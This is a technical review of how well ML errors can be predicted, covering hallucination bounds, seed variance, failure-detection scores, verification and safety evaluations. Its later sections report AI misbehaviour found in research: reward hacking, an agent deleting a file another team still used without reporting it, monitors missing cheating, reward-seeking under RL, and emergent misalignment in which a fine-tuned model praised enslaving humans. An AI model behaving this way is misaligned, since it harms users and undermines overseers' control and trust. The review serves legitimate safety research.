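A model can improve on average and still predict rare events badly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall in 2020–2024, but did worse on the few cyclones that turned suddenly. Forecasters can identify these cyclones only after they turn.

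### Improbable tasks and improbable answers

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts from this that such models will make more errors when the task is rare in the training text, when the input is improbable, and when the correct answer is improbable. The prediction applies even to tasks with an exact rule, where probability should not matter.

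One such task is the cipher rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". Suppose a model has partly decoded a word, and the letters favour the right word over a wrong one by 5 to 1. If the wrong word is 20 times as likely in that sentence, the combined odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. If the right word is 20 times as likely instead, the odds are 100 to 1 in its favour. The cipher should therefore be much easier to decode when the hidden message is an ordinary sentence. The models in the study could decode rot-13 and form acronyms, though imperfectly, and the researchers found a number of weaknesses with this approach.

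These predictions come from the training problem, so a person can make them, and list the groups they identify, before seeing a model's answers. One can estimate how common a task is or use a separate language model to score how probable an input is. The probability of the right answer is harder to use because calculating it usually requires knowing the answer. Scoring the model's own answer instead could mislead, since the model is expected to replace an unusual right answer with a more probable wrong one.

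Lists of difficult tasks can go out of date quickly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in steps before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Like the running count that makes parity easy, the steps turn an unusual question into a series of familiar ones. A model that can run code could decode any rot-13 message exactly, however odd the sentence. A prediction based on the probability of a task therefore needs to be retested whenever models gain a new way of working.

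### Facts that appear once

Language models also hallucinate, meaning they confidently state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on how often this happens in a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Their argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people.

1. Count the people whose birthday appears exactly once in the training text, and divide by the total number of birthday statements. Suppose the result is 20%.
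2. Remove one statement at random. With probability 20%, the remaining text says nothing about that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source should therefore concern a person missing from the training text about 20% of the time. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.
3. For a missing person, the model can do no better than guess among 365 dates, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365.
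4. If the model guesses whenever the text would have given a date, its error rate is about 20%.

The fourth step requires calibration, which here means that the responses the model considers highly probable are as common in the training text as in its own output. A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" about every missing person. But the text gives a date in 20% of these cases, so the mismatch, δ, would be 0.2. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

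For birthdays, the exact theorem says that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training statements. With a share of 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum depends heavily on N.

| Training statements | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | None |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

The share is a fraction of statements, not of people. If eight of ten statements give Einstein's birthday and two other people appear once each, the share is 2/10, although two of the three people appear only once. The model doesn't necessarily get the facts seen once wrong. It may memorize them, and their number is used only to estimate how much is missing from the training data.

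The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one right answer chosen at random, and that users ask about people as often as the text mentions them. The first assumption is generous to the model, since false statements in the text would probably add errors. The second is restrictive, because many facts follow patterns and a model can infer some that it has never read.

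The first version of the argument, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had further limits. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one assumes something about how probable different facts are. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) stresses that the bound depends on assumptions about the training distribution as well as on calibration.

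The most important objection is that people rarely use base models. Further training can make a model less calibrated and teach it to admit ignorance, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues agree, noting that a database that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise responds "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They attribute the false answers that remain after further training to how developers grade models. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong. If a test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average.

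Language models were known to invent facts before anyone proved these bounds, so the theory began as an explanation. A developer can still use it to make predictions about a new base model by counting the facts in the training text before training starts. The formula gives only an average rate, but the reasoning behind it also identifies patternless facts that the text never mentions as a source of errors. If the model gives a specific date for a birthday of this kind, the date is almost certainly wrong, and the developer can know this without knowing the true date. Listing these facts requires access to the training text and a search that recognizes every way of stating them. The list is no longer useful if the model can look the birthday up.

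## How predictable single errors are, and what a theory must beat

Most errors are less predictable than an invented birthday. Random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, affect which inputs a network gets wrong.

### The same training, different errors

A computer generates these random choices from a number called the seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The networks classified 94.42% of the test images correctly on average, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. Most of that gap came from chance differences in how the runs did on those particular test images. Jordan estimates that accuracy on unlimited new images of the same kind would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points.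 One run is therefore enough to estimate the average error across runs.

The networks classified test image 776 correctly in 36.2% of runs and image 796 in 60.7%. They got both right in 21.83% of runs, very close to the 21.97% expected if the two errors were independent. Errors on nearly all other pairs of images were also close to independent, so a network's mistake on one hard image gives almost no information about its other mistakes.

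For example, suppose ten networks that differ only in their seeds classify the same 100 images.

| Number of images | Networks that misclassify each one | Best forecast of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 8 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

Each network makes six errors on average. A theory that averages over seeds can at best predict the last column, which is the same for all ten networks. Someone using that column to guess which six images a network gets wrong would choose the two that every network gets wrong and any four of the other eight, and would be right about four of the six on average.

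This limits the rescaled Brier score, which is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who always forecasts the average error rate. The best forecasts in the table have a Brier score of 8 × 0.25/100 = 0.02, and always forecasting 6% scores 0.056, so the highest possible rescaled score is about 0.65. The same calculation can be done for CIFAR-10 with Jordan's figures. If errors were independent, the error rate on the 10,000 test images would have a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, which implies a best possible Brier score of 10,000 × 0.00145² = 0.021. Always forecasting the average error rate scores 0.053, so the highest possible rescaled score is about 0.60, even for a forecaster who knows every label and every image's exact error probability.

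For tasks with two classes, the ceiling follows from class-wise calibration, a property that Yiding Jiang and colleagues described in 2021. For example, of the images that 30% of trained networks label "cat", about 30% are cats.

1. Suppose a share q of networks choose A for an image. By calibration, A is the right answer with probability q.
2. A randomly chosen network is wrong if it chooses A when the answer is B, or B when the answer is A. The probability of this is 2q(1 − q).
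3. A forecaster who knows the label knows that the error probability is q or 1 − q. In both cases the best expected Brier score is q(1 − q), half the value in step 2.

The best possible Brier score is therefore half the average error rate. For a classifier with a 5% error rate, this caps the explained variance in errors at 0.47. Jordan derived the matching formula for the variation in test error and checked it on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, where it fitted with R² = 0.996. Two networks disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so if calibration holds, their disagreement rate estimates their average error without labels.

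A theory could in principle account for the seed, but it would have to model the training run in extreme detail. Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit in the starting weights can alter a network's predictions as much as changing the seed does. Jordan reproduced this, though the result depends on how long training lasts. A regularized linear model, by contrast, has one best solution and hardly varies between runs. Kernel regression with a fixed kernel also has one solution, so it leaves out much of the variation between runs that makes single errors hard to predict.

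### Equal in testing, different in use

The seed matters more when new inputs differ from the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models may behave very differently on data from other domains. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of ImageNet test images, but on 51% of images from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Some of these disagreements are between two wrong answers, so two networks can disagree often and still have similar accuracy.

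Under such shifts, even the average error can depend on the seed. Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers and estimated that their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. With that much variation, 50 networks will typically include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. Fine-tuning can also be unstable without such a shift. When the language model BERT was fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 points for the larger one.

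Outside the training range, a forecast made before training therefore has to cope with an unsettled network as well as an unknown target.

### Simple predictors and how to score them

Someone who already has the trained network doesn't face the ceiling set by the seed, because the seed's effects are in the weights. Several simple methods use the network to estimate which of its answers are wrong:

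- Confidence is the highest probability in the output. If a classifier gives "four" a probability of 0.7 and "nine" 0.3, its confidence is 0.7.
- An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The more their outputs differ on an input, the more doubtful the answer.
- Distance scores measure how far an input lies from the training data, usually in terms of the network's internal features.
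- A probe is a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations. It learns to recognize errors from examples where someone has recorded whether the network was right.

Researchers compare such methods by checking how well each one ranks right answers above wrong ones. The table lists five answers in order of confidence and shows what happens as a user accepts more of them.

| Confidence | Right? | Coverage (share accepted) | Risk (error rate among accepted answers) |
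|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| 0.90 | No | 60% | 33% |
| 0.80 | Yes | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | No | 100% | 40% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. The ranking here is correct for five of the six such pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. A random ranking scores about 0.5. The area under the risk–coverage curve, AURC, is the average of the last column, about 20%. It would be 13% if both errors were ranked last.

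AURC also falls when the classifier itself becomes more accurate, which AUROC ignores. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes AURC and proposes AUGRC, which counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs. In the example, AUGRC is 16%. AURC and AUGRC differ most on very confident errors. If the most confident answer were wrong, the risk at 20% coverage would be 100%, but accepted errors would make up only 20% of all inputs.

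### The case for plain confidence

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared confidence with more elaborate scores on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. They also tested damaged images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes. Confidence was the best score or close to it everywhere except on new classes. (In some cases the winning version averaged the output over 50 passes with random units switched off.)

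The results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 show the pattern. The figures are AURC multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better.

| Test images | Confidence | Distance from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Damaged images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make confidence look worse at predicting errors than it is. Very confident classifiers give probabilities so close to 1 that they are rounded to exactly 1, which erases the ranking among those answers. At the standard 32-bit precision, this affected about 82% of CIFAR-10 images for the vision transformer, and the AUROC of its confidence scores was 0.86, compared with 0.95 at 64-bit precision. A new score could therefore appear better than confidence only because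 the confidence baseline was rounded.

Later work mostly supports the finding. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, again found that simple probability scores were best at detecting misclassified images, for both convolutional networks and transformers. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and reports that elaborate alternatives rarely do better, although a benchmark on medical images found no single best method.

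The most successful alternative to using confidence alone is a method that adds to it. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 20 methods on damaged and unusual versions of ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average AUROC for two networks.

| Score | Vision transformer | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8318 |
| Distance to nearby training examples | 0.4939 | 0.6837 |
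| Confidence combined with a refined distance | 0.8545 | 0.8406 |

Distance adds little because it mostly measures how clearly the features separate the classes, which the output probabilities already reflect. Shin and Kim therefore remove the main directions of variation and measure distance in what remains, using only training examples of the predicted class. Across five networks, combining this distance with confidence matched or beat confidence alone by AUROC in 379 of 385 test conditions and was only slightly worse in the other six. The combination still can't detect a confident error on an image that looks typical of the wrong class.

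Jaeger and colleagues' conclusion therefore needs a small amendment. Plain confidence is no longer always the best score for finding errors, but replacing it with distance alone is usually a mistake, and combining the two often helps very little.

### Ensembles and learned predictors

Jaeger and colleagues did not test ensembles of separately trained networks, which can distinguish ambiguity from disagreement between networks even when the average output is the same. If two networks each give "cat" and "dog" 50%, both outputs indicate an ambiguous picture. If one gives "cat" 100% and the other gives "dog" 100%, the average is still 50% for each label, but the networks disagree.

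Both ambiguity and unfamiliarity cause errors, so a measure of disagreement alone misses some of them. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that the confidence of the averaged output was better for rejecting wrong answers, while disagreement was better for detecting images from another dataset. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) also found that disagreement was better for detecting unfamiliar inputs. When five networks trained on intensive-care patients were tested on newborns, disagreement detected the newborns as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for confidence. This test didn't measure whether the predictions for newborns were wrong, so it provides little evidence about finding errors.

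Predictors that learn from a network's record have had mixed results. ConfidNet, one of the methods Jaeger and colleagues tested, adds a component that learns to estimate the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Its AURC on tissue samples was about half that of a convolutional network's own confidence (5.0 against 10.1, again multiplied by 1,000), but on wildlife photographs it was more than double (143 against 62).

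Learned predictors can be more useful for groups of inputs than for single ones. *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* (O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) fits a decision tree to a network's internal features on labelled test images. The tree divides the images into regions and records the error rate in each. Forecasting the error rate in a new setting then only requires knowing what share of the new images falls into each region. If 80% fall into a region with 2% errors and 20% into a region with 30% errors, the forecast is 7.6%. The tree marks images outside every tested region as unknown.

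This method made the best forecasts in 13 of 15 tests involving pedestrians, melanomas and animals, without labels for the new images. O'Brien and colleagues could also use the regions to identify misclassified images when the network performed poorly. The forecast assumes that the error rate within each region stays the same in the new setting, an assumption that a large shift could violate. But a theory of group errors would still need to beat this method, which requires no knowledge of the target function beyond the original test labels.

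For language models, confidence is harder to define. The probability of a right answer may be split among several wordings, so each can look unlikely even when the model is reliable. The assessors in PredictaBoard, the benchmark described at the start, avoid this problem because they don't use the model's output. A theory that predicts errors from the question alone should therefore be compared mainly with assessors, while one that examines the model's output should also be compared with confidence.

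### Scores derived from theory

The kernel bound's measure of poor coverage, P(x), becomes an uncertainty score for a neural network when the kernel is the NTK. It may not find errors well, because a digit halfway between a four and a nine may have many similar training examples, which makes P(x) small, but the network can easily misclassify it.

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) uses the theory to modify the networks in an ensemble so that, at infinite width, their spread matches the uncertainty of a Gaussian process. For ensembles of ten networks trained on MNIST and tested on both digits and letters, the methods differed clearly in how well confidence tracked error. They did not differ clearly in a harder test, in which networks trained on CIFAR-10 were also shown house numbers. The modified ensembles had among the lowest error rates on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

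In *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) sample linearized versions of a single trained network to approximate the same kind of uncertainty with the empirical NTK. They report that this often takes several times less computation than competing methods and performs as well as the best of them. These results don't establish that the kernel identifies errors that the network's confidence misses.

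The clearest success for a theory-inspired score comes from outside kernel theory. Late in training, a classifier's internal features often approach a simple geometry called neural collapse, in which examples of each class bunch together and the class averages spread out at equal angles. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this geometry in a three-step method that ranks unlabelled test inputs so that testers find errors early.

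1. Choose 30 saved versions of the network from the last 90% of training. The selection favours versions that differ in how evenly the classes' weight vectors are spread.
2. For each input, measure how far each version's probabilities lie from the final network's. If they change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.3.
3. Add a score for a small gap between the final network's two highest probabilities, and put the inputs with the largest totals first.

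The table compares this ranking with confidence and with TDPR, a ranker that learns from labelled errors and uses the network's training history. A score of 1 means every error comes before every correct answer.

| Data and network | Confidence | TDPR | Neural-collapse ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.942 | 0.922 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 0.909 | 0.871 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.886 | 0.877 | 0.904 |
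| News topics, transformer | 0.828 | 0.862 | 0.898 |
| Film reviews, transformer | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.844 |
| Images altered to fool the network, average of six networks | 0.895 | 0.946 | 0.937 |

On unaltered data, the neural-collapse ranking beat confidence in 13 of 14 combinations of dataset and network. The margins were mostly small for images and larger for text transformers. On altered images, TDPR did best.

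The theory's contribution to this success is less certain. Averaged over the 14 combinations, confidence scored 0.883 and the changes between saved versions scored 0.885 on their own. Using neural collapse to choose the versions raised the second score to 0.903, and the full method reached 0.909. The selection step therefore matters, but it deliberately picks versions that differ from one another, and another way of choosing varied versions might work just as well. Neural collapse also doesn't imply that unstable predictions are wrong.

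Neural collapse can also help choose a detector for unfamiliar images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier predicted a shortlist of suitable detectors from eight measurements of a network's geometry. They fitted the predictor on one architecture and applied it to another. The average gap to the best available detector was 55–80% smaller for the best detector on the shortlist than for the strongest fixed choice. This comparison favours the shortlist, because a user would still have to pick one detector from it.

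Liu and colleagues also tried their ranking on two language models, counting an output as a failure if it shared too few word pairs with a reference text. The ranking scored 0.706 on OPT-125m, the best of the methods compared, and 0.587 on GPT-2, slightly below the best score of 0.596. Both models are tiny by current standards, and word-pair overlap is a crude test of whether an answer is right. The method also needs versions of the model saved during training or fine-tuning, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

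## Use in safety evaluations

Ranking a network's answers by how doubtful they are helps someone decide which ones to check. Safety evaluation is harder because it has to support decisions about inputs that nobody will check. Aviation regulators have looked to learning theory for help with such decisions. Evaluations of the largest AI models rely mostly on samples of the models' behaviour.

### Guarantees for aircraft

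The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published an AI roadmap in February 2020 and its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021. Around the same time, it ran two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, one on a network that guides landings from camera images and the other on a network that spots nearby aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes the development process that came out of these projects. After training, developers evaluate a single network on test data. They establish what performance they can guarantee on new inputs and how the network fails, and include both results in the safety assessment.

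Guarantees based on the network's complexity, like those in the section on theorems, are usually too loose to use in safety evaluations. For a network with a VC dimension of 10 million, guaranteeing a gap of less than one percentage point between training and test error would take about 100 billion training images, even if the constant in the bound were 1.

A guarantee based on separate test data is much tighter. If n test images come independently from the same distribution as future inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

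true error ≤ test error + √(ln(k/δ) / 2n),

where k is the number of networks that developers compare on those images. With 10,000 images, one network and δ = 0.01, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. With 1,000 networks it is 2.4 points. Cima and colleagues warn that trying several models on the test data can invalidate the guarantee unless developers control it carefully, and k is the correction for this when they fix the candidates in advance.

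The guarantee also depends on two conditions that the formula omits. First, future inputs must come from the distribution that the developers identified from the system's requirements. Cima and colleagues call this an essential prerequisite, and therefore want a monitor on the aircraft that detects unfamiliar inputs. Second, the network on the aircraft must behave like the one that was tested. Engineers often adapt a network to different hardware after training, and strictly speaking the adapted version is a different function.

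Even a tight guarantee is far weaker than aviation requires. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. If a system passes all of n independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate of one in a billion this way would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

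Engineers can make do with a less accurate network by combining its outputs over time. Suppose the network misses an aircraft in 1% of camera frames, and the full system fails only after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is one in ten billion. But if the network misses the aircraft in every frame with low sun, and those frames make up the entire 1%, the chance is 1%. The average error is the same in both cases, so a guarantee about average error doesn't distinguish between them. Engineers need a group prediction to assess the safety of the whole system, because it depends on how the errors cluster.

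### Certifying the region around an input

Formal verification avoids the question of what new inputs will look like. A verifier takes a trained network and a region of inputs and tries to prove that the output satisfies some condition everywhere in that region. The simplest method passes ranges of values through the network. For example, take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one score:

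score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose a positive score means "obstacle". At the input (1, 0.5), the score is 1.25. To check every input within 0.1 of that in each coordinate:

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLU units leave them unchanged.
3. The score is at least 1.3 − 0.35 = 0.95, so the network reports an obstacle throughout the region.

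This proof covers infinitely many inputs and makes no assumption about the data. For a margin of 0.5, the same method fails to prove safety. The sum can be as low as 0.5 and the difference as high as 1.5, which gives a lower limit of 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. But the lowest sum and the highest difference occur at different inputs, so the score never falls below 0.25 in that region. The method's failure is therefore not evidence of an error.

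An exact verifier can check each combination of units being on or off, but the number of combinations can double with every added unit. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, so researchers don't expect a method that is fast in every case. They still verified properties of networks with 300 hidden units each, built for a prototype collision-avoidance system. One such property was that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

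The lower bounds on uniform error apply to algorithms that are given only sampled values of an unknown function. A verifier can avoid these bounds because it has access to the network's weights, but it cannot supply the condition to check. For collision avoidance, engineers can specify the right advice over a whole region of inputs. For photographs, they usually require the label to stay the same near a given image, so if the network mislabels that image, the proof only shows that it gives nearby images the same wrong label. Proofs around 10,000 test images also leave out almost every other image, including all those taken in weather that the test set lacks. For a chatbot, most of the conditions that matter, such as giving honest advice, have no agreed mathematical form.

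### What a sample of tests leaves open

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes tests of frontier models, the most capable models available, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the four newest reports, scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

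Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The scenarios span 11 environments, and the testers run each variant five times.

These scores are useful for comparing models on the same tasks, but they are averages. A score of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. An agent of the second kind would be safe for most users but quite unsafe for some. Five runs of a single variant are too few to show whether an agent cheats on it, because an agent that cheats 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five. Results for individual scenarios and more runs would both help.

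More runs don't help predict how a model will behave on tasks unlike those in the test. The formula for aircraft assumes that test inputs and future inputs come from one distribution. Gray Swan's researchers write their own scenarios and keep them private to keep them out of training data. This keeps memorization from inflating the scores, but users' tasks will still differ from the scenarios in ways that nobody has measured.

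The count of failures can be wrong too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for cheating in its own evaluations with an automated monitor, a language model that reads all of another model's reasoning and actions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. For example, if the monitor caught 80% of cheating and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 4% would mean a true rate of 5%. This correction is easy for kinds of cheating that people have already identified by hand, but much less reliable for kinds they have not thought of.

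Evaluating one model also provides little evidence about its successor. Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, has made evaluations its second priority for this reason. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* argues that evaluations cannot show what the next generation of models will do, and that researchers should study how trends in training shape behaviour.

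### Estimating behaviours too rare to see

A model that passes a thousand tests may still misbehave once in a million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates such risks from a smaller sample of queries. It measures the probability that each query produces a certain bad response, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. If the bad response is a fixed string of words, its probability is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word, so we can measure a probability of one in a million without sampling a million responses.

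The forecast uses the queries with the largest probabilities. Let p be the largest probability among n queries. The method assumes that −log p shrinks as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the largest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The factor is then 2/3, and we can apply it again for each further tenfold increase.

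| Number of queries | Largest probability of the bad response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

In this example, a thousand tests with one response each would almost certainly show nothing wrong, but among a million users, at least one would probably have a substantial chance of seeing the bad response. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for behaviours such as giving dangerous chemical instructions and taking power-seeking actions, and the forecasts held up when the number of queries increased by up to a thousandfold.

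The assumption about the tail comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. It includes nothing about how networks learn. The method can forecast how bad the worst query will be, but not which query it will be, and it requires future queries to come from the same source as the sample. A new kind of user could invalidate the forecast, just as a change in climate can invalidate a flood estimate.

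Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, have tried to use the model's internals as well. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate how often a small transformer produces a given rare word when its inputs come from a known distribution.

Importance sampling draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause the output, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose one input in 100,000 contains a certain phrase, and half of those inputs cause the output. The true rate is five in a million, so 1,000 ordinary samples would probably contain no cases. If we draw inputs so that half contain the phrase, about 250 of 1,000 cause the output. We count each as 0.00002 of a case, because the phrase is 50,000 times more common in this sample than in ordinary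 inputs. The estimate is then 250 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or five in a million.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a simple probability distribution to the network's internal values and calculates how often those values would produce the output. For example, suppose the output occurs when a score is above zero, and in ordinary samples the score has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the score is normally distributed, it is positive about once in 3.5 million inputs. But if one input in 100,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 to the score, the true rate is about 35 times as high, even though the phrase hardly changes the mean or standard deviation.

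Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Extrapolation relies on a Gaussian assumption, as do the error formulas for wide networks. This assumption did little harm to forecasts of an average, but an estimate of a rare event depends almost entirely on exceptional cases. Importance sampling has to find the inputs that cause the output, so it can miss a trigger phrase that has no detectable effect until the whole phrase is present.

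### Why traits spread during training

The methods described so far need a finished model. Other researchers study which traits a model will pick up during reinforcement learning (RL), in which a grader scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several labs, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to let researchers test arguments that have mostly been qualitative.

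*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) pursues a similar aim with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let pᵢ be the probability of response i, and let zᵢ be 1 if the response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. In the simplest case, a round of training multiplies each pᵢ by wᵢ/w̄, where wᵢ measures how strongly training favours the response and w̄ is the average of wᵢ. The change in the share of responses with the trait is then

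Σ pᵢ(wᵢ/w̄)zᵢ − Σ pᵢzᵢ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

The covariance is positive if responses with the trait tend to score higher than the rest, even if the grader ignores the trait. Suppose 30% of a model's answers have a confident tone. They earn 0.7 on average because they happen to be right more often, and the other answers earn 0.5. If training favours answers in proportion to their reward, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042 and the mean reward w̄ is 0.56. The share of confident answers therefore rises by 0.042 / 0.56, or 7.5 percentage points, to 37.5%.

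The paper demonstrates this in a toy model with a finite list of possible actions. The reward depends on an action's hidden quality and not on the trait, but the trait is correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both curves. A trait that no available action displayed could not spread, however well it would have scored. The equation also gives this result, because the covariance is zero when every zᵢ is zero.

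The equation's forecasts have the same limits as those of the one-step formula for fine-tuning in the section on ordinary networks. It describes the next step exactly in this simple setting, but predicting a whole run requires knowing how the covariance will change. If confident answers are no longer right more often than other answers, the pressure toward confidence disappears. The equation also covers only the prompts used in training. Whether the confident tone carries over to other prompts depends on how the network generalizes, which a theory of selection alone doesn't determine.

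A broader prediction may need less detail. Apollo Research's framework implies that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. A trick for passing one set of coding tests gets no reward elsewhere, while working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment. This is a substantive warning because varied training is normally used to make models generalize better.

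Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested an existing idea, that RL encourages models to care about their grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved from early to late in an RL run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned each version on invented documents describing what its grader liked and what another authority, such as its users, liked. They expected later versions to be more sensitive to beliefs about the grader, and later versions did side with the grader more.

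The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and found no such effect. A negative result in any one model hardly counts against the hypothesis, because the hypothesis doesn't specify how much RL is enough. Someone who believes it could reply that Olmo 3 had too little RL, or the wrong kind. The hypothesis predicts the direction of a change, but for now each model still has to be measured to find out whether the change occurred.

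### Emergent misalignment

The hardest known test for such a theory came from a small fine-tuning experiment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant gave the user insecure code without disclosing the flaws. The resulting model also gave harmful answers in conversations unrelated to code, including malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

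In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Fine-tuning on the same code then did not produce the broad change. So the code alone can't fully explain the change, and what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions apparently mattered too.

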